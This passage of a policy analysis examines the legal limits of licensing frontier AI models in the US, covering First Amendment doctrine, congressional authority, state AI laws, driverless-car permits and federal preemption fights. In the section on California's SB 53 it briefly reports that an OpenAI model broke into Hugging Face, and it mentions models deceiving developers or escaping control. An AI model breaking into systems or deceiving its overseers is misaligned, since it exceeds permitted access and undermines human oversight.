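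Under *Freedman*, people can also challenge a licensing scheme without first applying for a licence. Heron's developer could release the model without a permit and challenge the statute as a defence if penalised. Few companies would take that risk if losing cost $1 million a day, the minimum fine in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

### Is a model speech?

The Supreme Court had never decided whether software or a chatbot's answers count as speech when *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examined the legal limits of model licensing. The closest precedent comes from a lower court. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government controlled encryption as a military technology and told him he needed an export licence, so he sued.

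In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to explain ideas to one another. They therefore considered the licence rule a prior restraint, and found that it lacked the *Freedman* safeguards because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. By then the rule was part of the Export Administration Regulations, the same body of rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

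This precedent is weaker than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before that panel ruled. The decision's reasoning also applies less well to model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay on a stricter Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, adds that no human writes the weights or can read them. Mark agrees about weights but thinks the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model. So a developer would have a better speech claim for publishing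 Heron's training code than for publishing its weights.

A model's answers are a harder case. Salib, a law professor, argues that they are not protected speech in themselves because no protected speaker is communicating anything, and compares AI to a loudspeaker, a tool for speech that the government may regulate more freely than speech itself. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, considers it safer to treat AI output as speech than to let the government decide which outputs to allow. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models themselves have a claim to be "pure speech", though it accepts that lawmakers can still regulate AI systems. Mark takes a middle position, arguing that a person who uses a model to say something keeps the right to say it, whatever the model's status.

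The disagreement is over safety tests rather than bans on political criticism. Even the Lawfare essay defending safety laws accepts that courts should strike down a ban on AI criticism of the government. If a permit condition made Heron refuse to write a pamphlet attacking the president, it would restrict what the user who asked for it can say and what others can read.

Courts judge a rule on speech much more strictly if it targets particular content. The government must usually show that such a rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this test, which is called strict scrutiny. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. Courts have applied this more lenient test to rules on software that unlocks copy-protected films, because those rules concerned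 what the code did.

A test of whether Heron can break into a replica of a hospital's network would probably count as content-neutral. A test of whether it gives instructions for making a virus more contagious is harder to classify, because the result depends on the meaning of what Heron writes. Mark thinks such a test might face strict scrutiny and could survive it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. The case for restricting the virus instructions seems stronger.

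The distinction also affects which procedural safeguards a permit needs. In 2002 the Court held that Chicago did not need the *Freedman* safeguards for a content-neutral permit to hold events in its parks, although officials still had to follow adequate standards and courts had to be able to review refusals. A narrow permit covering only hacking risks might qualify for the same treatment. But safety training can unintentionally change a model's other answers, including political ones, so developers could argue that even a neutral test changes speech.

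A permit would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if the agency demanded changes to the written principles that some developers use to shape a model's values. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of those documents raises First Amendment problems. Officials would be editing a text about values that people wrote for others to read, even if they described the demand as a safety measure.

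Mark concludes that the First Amendment does not rule out licensing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, supervised the project. It calls the paper a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic about regulating models whose weights anyone can download, arguing that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to do so.

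Because the law is uncertain, Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licence for weights should include First Amendment protections, even if courts might not require them. This is sensible, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole scheme after years of work. But if the agency must prove a danger in court within weeks, it will sometimes lose for lack of evidence, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. *Freedman* reduces that problem by allowing a brief restraint on publication while a judge decides.

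### Authority from Congress

An agency could not create a permit system on its own, even if courts decided that models were not speech. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), finding that Congress had not clearly authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to use standards for coal plants to push electricity production towards gas, wind and solar. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

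Mark is certain that a permit for frontier models would raise a major question, and finds no existing agency with the necessary power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies in defence emergencies. Mark argues that this law might let officials give approved customers priority for computing power, but was not meant to keep products off the market.

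This protects against a president who wants to build a permit system out of an old statute, but only if someone sues and the restriction lasts long enough for a court to rule. In June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to impose controls on one company at a time, and withdrew them within three weeks.

Congress would also have to decide how the agency can change its rules. Mark argues that the ordinary process is too slow to keep up with AI. A significant federal rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, and a second White House review of up to 90 days. That totals 210 to 240 days, plus the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. At OpenAI's recent pace of one release every 54 days, a company would release about four models before a new test took effect. If the agency wanted to send developers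 new standard questions, a separate law on government paperwork could add 208 days of preparation and a final review of up to 60 days.

Mark wants Congress to exempt the agency from much of this. But these slow procedures also protect companies. During a comment period, a developer can see a proposed test and point out that only its model would fail. An agency that could rewrite its tests overnight could aim one at a company it disliked. Congress could let urgent changes take effect at once. They would expire after a few months unless the agency had considered public comments and justified the changes in writing. Courts could then overturn a change the agency could not reasonably explain, as they can with other federal rules.

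### Favours, content and loyalty

Groups that agree on little else object that officials could use permits for political ends. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, expects officials to punish companies they dislike, and thinks the danger is especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive content. He argues that the Food and Drug Administration can already order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. He also worries that officials would favour companies with good connections.

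In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how a permit power might gradually be used against speech. At first the government might ask a company to show that its model won't help anyone build a cyber weapon. A later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The company would find any such condition hard to refuse because the officials setting it would control the company's revenue.

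Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and conformed to "core socialist values". The example shows how officials can turn registration into a licence. It is a less useful guide to how far American officials could go, because an American company could challenge an ideological condition in an independent court with a strong First Amendment claim.

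In May, Loesel favoured keeping voluntary testing at CAISI instead. The Fable order has since shown how little protection voluntary testing gives a company.

The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, worries mostly about the present administration. It points to the Defense Department's attempt since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to President Trump's order against "woke AI", which governs the models that federal agencies buy. In the centre's article, Conner can easily imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. The government could also make the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election. Or the president could hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which his family had invested release its own.

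These scenarios are hypothetical, as Conner says of the party committees. Neither he, Londoño nor Loesel documents a case in which American officials made approval of a model depend on its political content. The evidence of hostility to a particular company is stronger, since the administration took two separate actions against Anthropic within five months, but a bad relationship does not prove that the June order was retaliation. When the process is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are worried or vindictive.

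### When a request becomes a threat

The Constitution already limits informal government pressure on speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim by the NRA, a gun-rights group, that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop dealing with it. The NRA said she threatened the insurers with investigations because she disliked its advocacy. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Vullo replied that she had only expressed the government's own views.

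The justices unanimously sided with the NRA. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats to suppress its speech. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly" (quoted in FIRE's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*). The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes convincing from coercing. To tell them apart, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

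Some of these signs were present when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Commerce Department had shown two weeks earlier that it could cut off a company's models, and its export chief later told Congress that developers knew about the department's tools. But OpenAI's announcement described the request as part of its continuing work with the government, and the company did not say that anyone had threatened it. Even if OpenAI proved coercion, it would also have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, and a request made because of the model's hacking ability would probably fall outside *Vullo*.

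*Vullo* is also hard to use. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true because the case had not reached trial. The NRA still had to prove them, but an appeals court dismissed its suit against Vullo in 2025 before it could, according to the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. A company that had complied with a private request would have to prove a similar case with fewer documents, against officials whose goodwill it still needed.

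### Would a statute protect companies better?

Many supporters of a permit law reply that it would restrain officials who already have this leverage. Even Londoño, who dislikes approval rules, wants Congress to replace the informal system with one that has clear limits and outside checks.

The reply is persuasive for a crude abuse of power. Today, officials who wanted to punish Heron's developer because its chief executive had insulted the president could privately ask the company to postpone the launch, perhaps leaving no public record. Under a good permit law, they would need to find that Heron had failed a published test, explain the failure in writing before a deadline, and defend the explanation in court. The company could compare its results with those of a rival whose model had passed. Officials could still lie, but they would need testers to cooperate and would leave evidence for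 a judge.

A law that let officials refuse any model they considered "contrary to the national interest" would give them a respectable reason for almost any refusal. Congress could instead list a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on hospitals, and forbid the agency to consider political opinions in a model's answers. That would make the permit easier to defend under the First Amendment and leave officials less to bargain over. Congress should also say whether a company that passes the tests has a right to approval. Mark's work on due process suggests that, otherwise, it may be unclear when the company has a legal interest that officials must respect.

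Court review would still be slow compared with AI development. If a first ruling took four months, as it did in Maryland, a company releasing a model every 54 days would have two newer models ready before it learned whether the agency had wrongly blocked the first. It might need the same agency to approve those two, which is a strong reason not to sue. Some of the evidence would be classified. Judges can examine it in private, but they often defer to the executive branch on national security.

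Officials can also use a permit power to help their friends. An agency might answer one company's questions in a day and another's in three weeks, and still meet its deadline for both. The favoured company would have no reason to complain, and its rival might never find out. A public log of applications, requests for more information and decisions would make such a pattern easier to see, but it would not show any phone calls that led to it.

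Self-censorship by developers would be the hardest problem to prevent, because officials would not have to apply any pressure. Before applying for a permit, a developer that expects trouble might train Heron to avoid criticising the administration. The agency would then approve the model on time, for honest reasons, and there would be no refusal for a court to review. Companies that depend on federal contracts may already have a similar motive, but a permit requirement would give it to every developer the law covered.

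A permit law would also leave officials with their other powers, including export controls and the supply-chain designation. The Center for American Progress proposes disclosure and court review for any government attempt to restrict a model, "regardless of the authority used". Congress could enact those protections without creating a permit. A company worried mainly about retaliation would therefore have good reason to prefer a law that limited the government's existing powers over one that added a new power with better procedures. But limiting existing powers would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model that those powers did not cover.

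## What do the states already regulate, and do they use permits?

None of the main state AI laws requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. California, New York and Illinois make the largest developers write safety plans, while Colorado and Texas regulate particular uses of AI. But some states require permits for driverless cars, and local governments have a lot of influence over where companies may build data centres.

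States have passed hundreds of AI laws. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), most of them either do little more than, for example, set up a study committee, or place no duties on companies that develop or use AI models. The five laws described here do place duties on companies.

### Safety plans in California, New York and Illinois

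California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Even under that bill, developers would have judged the risk themselves and would not have needed an official's approval to release a model. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the new law "much narrower than its predecessor".

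The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about those risks, and how they protect unreleased model weights.

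The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Heron's hacking problem might fall outside this definition, because a criminal who directs the model at a hospital is arguably overseeing it.

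By the day of release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It could start selling Heron the same day, even if the results were alarming. If the company promised safeguards in its framework that Heron lacked, the state attorney general could sue, but only after the company had broken that promise.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which a release permit would not cover. Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers.

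Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's model injured nobody when it broke into Hugging Face. The break-in would probably have counted only if the model had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that deception had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

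New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on it. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor settled on a version that uses much of California's wording. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that she signed it in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

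The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may write further rules, including extra reporting requirements.

One provision resembles a permit, but the Act gives the office no power to reject a model as unsafe. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement mainly covers who owns the company and whom officials should contact. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

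Illinois went further on outside checks. The law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires large AI companies to write risk frameworks and undergo annual independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits examine developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing companies to prove their systems are safe before release. That would be close to a permit, but the other two accounts mention only frameworks and audits. A yearly audit doesn't delay the release of any particular model. A company matching OpenAI's recent pace would release six or seven models between audits.

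### Rules for particular uses in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's law concerns decisions that affect people's lives, whatever the size of the model behind them. The state's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care, and it would have required annual impact assessments. Many in the technology industry feared it would drive companies out of the state (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to start, so the earlier act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

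The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Suppose a landlord in Denver uses Heron to score prospective tenants and turns down a nurse. The landlord must have given notice that it uses AI in such decisions, and must explain in plain language within 30 days what part Heron played. The nurse can correct wrong personal data and ask for a review by someone with authority to change the decision, though the landlord must offer the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Heron's developer must supply documentation only if it sold or configured the model for decisions like this.

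Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take 40% of one employee's time.

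The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, mostly bans developing or using AI for certain harmful purposes. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system intending to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. State and local government bodies may not use AI for certain kinds of social scoring. A company again gets 60 days to fix a violation. It is not liable if somebody else misuses its system, so the law would do little about a developer whose model criminals used to attack a hospital.

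Texas has a voluntary "regulatory sandbox" in which AI companies can apply for approval to test a system for up to 36 months without licences that state law would otherwise require. Applicants must describe the system, its likely effects on the public and their plan for dealing with harm. A company that needs no licence has little reason to apply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | Texas HB 149 |
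|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Main target | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | AI in decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | Systems built or used for banned purposes |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | None | None |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | $20,000 per violation | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues |
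| State approval before release | No | No | No | No |

### Permits for driverless cars

The federal government does not approve ordinary cars before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The agency can test cars already on the market and order recalls. A manufacturer needs federal permission to sell a car that does not meet a standard, for instance because it has no steering wheel. The usual exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

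These standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. States have long licensed human drivers, and California extended licensing to self-driving car companies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering driverless cars to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

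Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all of these permissions on 2 October 2023, when another car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use, with immediate effect. It found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said the company had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

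The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads, though the company could still test with a human behind the wheel. Its rival Waymo kept operating. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service in the rest of the country too, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

California's approval had not prevented the crash. The permit was more useful afterwards, because it let the DMV stop one company within about three weeks without first winning a lawsuit. The DMV could also act on a suspicion that the company had withheld evidence, whereas the attorney general would have to sue an AI developer that misled California about a frontier model. But the DMV could take away most of Cruise's business in the state while the facts were still in dispute, so an AI agency with the same power would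 need to offer a quick hearing.

California's rules have since become more flexible. A 2024 law has allowed police since July 2026 to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, they had no driver to ticket. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area, a milder step than suspension. Texas had allowed driverless cars without a state permit since 2017, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring commercial operators to get state authorisation.

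State permits for driverless cars are only a partial model for regulating Heron. A driverless car does one job in a known place, and officials can count its crashes. Heron has many uses, and much of the harm it might do would happen outside the state that issued the permit.

### Local control over data centres

Local governments have a different kind of veto, over the data centres that AI uses. A company that wants to build one usually needs zoning approval, and often an air-quality permit for its generators or turbines. In July 2025, the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines at its site in Memphis.

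Control over building sites is a poor substitute for a permit on models. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and turbines, but Heron's developer can train the same model somewhere else. If enough towns refused, they could slow the whole industry, but this would hold back harmless models as much as dangerous ones. A federal permit for releasing models would not affect this local power unless Congress chose to override it.

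### The case for state action

Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that the states' great advantages are speed and closeness to the people affected. They also want states to try different rules so that Congress can learn from the results.

The states have been faster than Congress. Colorado's legislators introduced their replacement bill on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it 13 days later, after votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). The bill followed two years of argument over the first act, but Congress has argued about AI for longer and has still not passed a law on frontier models.

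Closeness matters most for harms that happen in a particular place. A Colorado legislator is well placed to hear from tenants whom an algorithm has rejected. Closeness matters less for an engineered virus, whose victims could live anywhere. States also don't always leave decisions to local governments, which are closer still. California let Cruise charge for rides around the clock over the objections of San Francisco officials, who had no power to stop it. Texas overrides all local rules on the use of AI, and California overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 on catastrophic risk from AI.

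State AI laws have produced little evidence so far. California's safety-plan law is less than a year old, New York's has not taken effect, and Colorado repealed its most ambitious rules before anyone could see how they worked. Driverless cars are a better example, because California required permits for them while Texas did not, and Texas eventually moved towards California's approach.

### The case against

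Companies often complain that 50 states could impose 50 sets of rules. Sanders and Schneier reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with varied state rules, and that AI companies already comply with different rules abroad, including stricter ones in the European Union. The comparison with other products is only partly convincing, because federal law limits how far states can depart from national standards for some of them, as it did with airbags and nutrition labels.

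So far the frontier-model laws overlap much more than they conflict. California and New York use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and their definitions of catastrophic risk are nearly identical. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a developer can send California the same facts it reported to New York. The law firm Davis Polk advises companies to reuse the procedures they built for California. The differences could grow, though, as New York's new office writes rules and other states pass their own versions.

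The laws are this consistent because other states copied California, which raises the opposite worry that one large state will set policy for the whole country. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. Voters in Ohio had no say in these laws, but the safety plans will affect the models they use.

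Frazier (2025) argues in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* that the Supreme Court's decision to uphold California's pork law may not help a state that regulates how companies train AI. A pig farmer can raise some animals to California's standards and sell the rest elsewhere, but AI developers do not train a separate model for each state. If California required a change in training, a company that wanted Californian customers would change the product for everyone.

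This is a strong objection to state rules about training, but SB 53 mostly requires companies to write, publish and follow their own plans. Developers can also vary some safeguards by location without retraining the model. A state permit would be more disruptive. If California delayed Heron for 90 days, the developer could launch in the other 49 states first, but going without California's customers for that long would be expensive, so the developer might well delay the launch everywhere.

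Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI in places such as schools and hospitals, but only the federal government could regulate how AI is trained and released. Colorado could keep most of its rules for landlords under this division, but California and New York would probably lose their safety plan requirements. The proposal would also bar states from licensing AI developers for at least three years unless they had a federal waiver.

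Frazier also objects that state "experiments" tend to become permanent, because few laws have an expiry date. SB 53 is a partial exception because, from 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of who is covered, though the legislature can ignore the advice. Colorado's repeal shows that a state can drop a law that looks too burdensome, at least when industry pushes hard. A harmless but useless reporting rule could last much longer, since few people would campaign against it.

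### What do the state laws cost?

There are few good measurements of what these laws cost companies, partly because New York's and Colorado's have not taken effect. Colorado's $46,190 is the state's enforcement budget. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the added cost there may come mostly from legal review, reports to the state and the risk of penalties.

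The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has published a much larger number. It estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. According to S&P Global (2025), the group expects the money to come from cheaper government purchases and from taxes on an AI-driven productivity boom. The figure therefore does not measure what companies spend on compliance.

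Federal revenue is about 17% of the country's economic output. If the whole $600 billion in the forecast came from extra revenue, output would have to be about $3.5 trillion higher over the decade. That is about $350 billion a year, or roughly 1% of the American economy today. Savings on government purchases would reduce the growth needed, but the forecast would still imply that state laws have a very large effect, even though most of them now require little or nothing of AI companies.

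The estimate is more plausible if states would otherwise pass much stricter laws, but then it depends on a guess about what 50 legislatures will do. It also leaves out any harm the laws prevent. A better estimate would compare what developers spend under SB 53 with what they spent on the same work before 2026. California will have a full year of experience with the law in January.

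## Why have attempts to override state AI laws failed so far?

Congress could override state AI laws with a single statute, but from July 2025 to early December 2026 it rejected or shelved every proposal to do so. The early proposals would have removed state laws without putting federal rules in their place, and politicians in both parties opposed them. President Trump then tried to override state laws without Congress, but he had little legal power to do so. The House bills of 2026 offered federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws, and since then the dispute has mostly been about the terms of that exchange.

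### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. States could have kept general laws that treat AI like other technology, but the bill included no federal safety rules for AI companies.

Republican leaders used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes. Everything in such a bill has to be mainly about federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the Senate version to $500 million in broadband grants, which a state could receive only if it paused its AI laws.

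Forty state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators opposed the moratorium, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that also opposed it. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

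That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium was lost once the deal with Blackburn collapsed, and Cruz himself then voted to remove it. A better sign of the opposition's strength is that the moratorium's supporters could not find a simple majority in a Senate with 53 Republicans.

In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of both parties objected, and leaders left the language out of the final text in December. The defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so Democrats had more power over it than over the budget bill.

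### Would a moratorium be constitutional?

A moratorium without federal rules might violate the ban on commandeering, since it would forbid states from enforcing their AI laws while imposing no requirements on AI companies. Such a moratorium looks a lot like the gambling statute that the Supreme Court struck down in *Murphy*.

Defenders of a moratorium could compare it with the airline statute, which the Court reads as giving airlines a federal right. The moratorium could similarly give Heron's developer a right to sell the model free of state AI rules. But airlines still had to follow many federal rules, while the developer would have almost none to follow, and the Court has not decided whether that difference matters. Congress has barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 without taxing it federally, and that ban is still in force, so a challenge to an AI moratorium could easily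 fail.

Cruz's version largely avoided this problem because a state could refuse the money. Congress may attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, related to the purpose of the spending, and not so costly to refuse that states have no real choice. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that Congress had left states no real choice by threatening them with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which was more than a tenth of the average state's budget. Shared equally among 50 states, $500 million is only $10 million each, and California would hardly have given up its AI laws for that. Some Democrats argued, however, that the wording also put states' shares of the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk, which would have made refusal much harder.

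The rule against burdening interstate commerce would not have prevented Congress from overriding state AI laws, since it limits only the states. It matters more to companies that want to challenge state laws without a federal statute. After the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law, a company cannot defeat a state AI law merely by showing that it affects business in other states. This is one reason the industry has worked so hard to persuade Congress to act.

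### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, soon after the attempt through the defence bill failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarises its two main threats. The attorney general would form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.

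Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that only Congress could override them. They are right, but a president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state and can tell agencies to use whatever discretion they have over grants. The order's effect therefore depended on whether the lawsuits succeeded and whether courts upheld the funding condition.

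The legal case for the funding condition is weak. Congress created the programme in 2021 to extend broadband and said nothing about AI laws. A state that lost money could argue that the Commerce Department had invented the condition and that it has little connection to the programme's purpose. Officials could reply that the condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for its networks, and that the department has more discretion over those funds. That discretion might justify telling a state how to spend the leftover money, but it is a poor justification for penalising the state over an unrelated law.

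A threat to withhold money can work even if it would fail in court, because a legislature may drop a bill rather than risk losing it. The threat did not stop every state. The governors of New York, Illinois and Connecticut signed AI laws in 2026.

The task force had to find a legal argument for each case. The order suggested that state AI laws might burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules, or be unlawful for some other reason. The pork decision weakens the commerce argument. The conflict argument requires a federal rule that the state law contradicts, and Congress has written very few rules about AI.

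On 1 July 2026 the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The idea, taken from the December order, is that a company might deceive its customers if a state made it alter a model's truthful answers, and federal law forbids deception.

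EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement is a weak basis for preemption because it is not a binding rule. The FTC's theory would also have little effect on California's SB 53, which does not require false answers. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the law the FTC used as its example.

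### The xAI lawsuits

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's 2024 act, which aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

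The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing only that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In the department's view, the act itself caused discrimination. Its complaint said that companies would have to check for different outcomes among racial and other groups, and would feel pressure to adjust their systems to even them out. The act also exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

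The Justice Department also had a procedural reason to rely on equal protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The judge let the department join on the day it asked.

The department's argument against the exemption had some force, since the Supreme Court has become much more hostile to race-conscious policies and struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Its argument against the duty to monitor outcomes was more ambitious, because federal employment law has long allowed claims against practices that put one racial group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if the employer did not intend it. A court that accepted the department's whole argument might cast doubt on those claims too. The argument would also be of little use against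 safety-plan laws such as SB 53, which do not require developers to compare racial groups.

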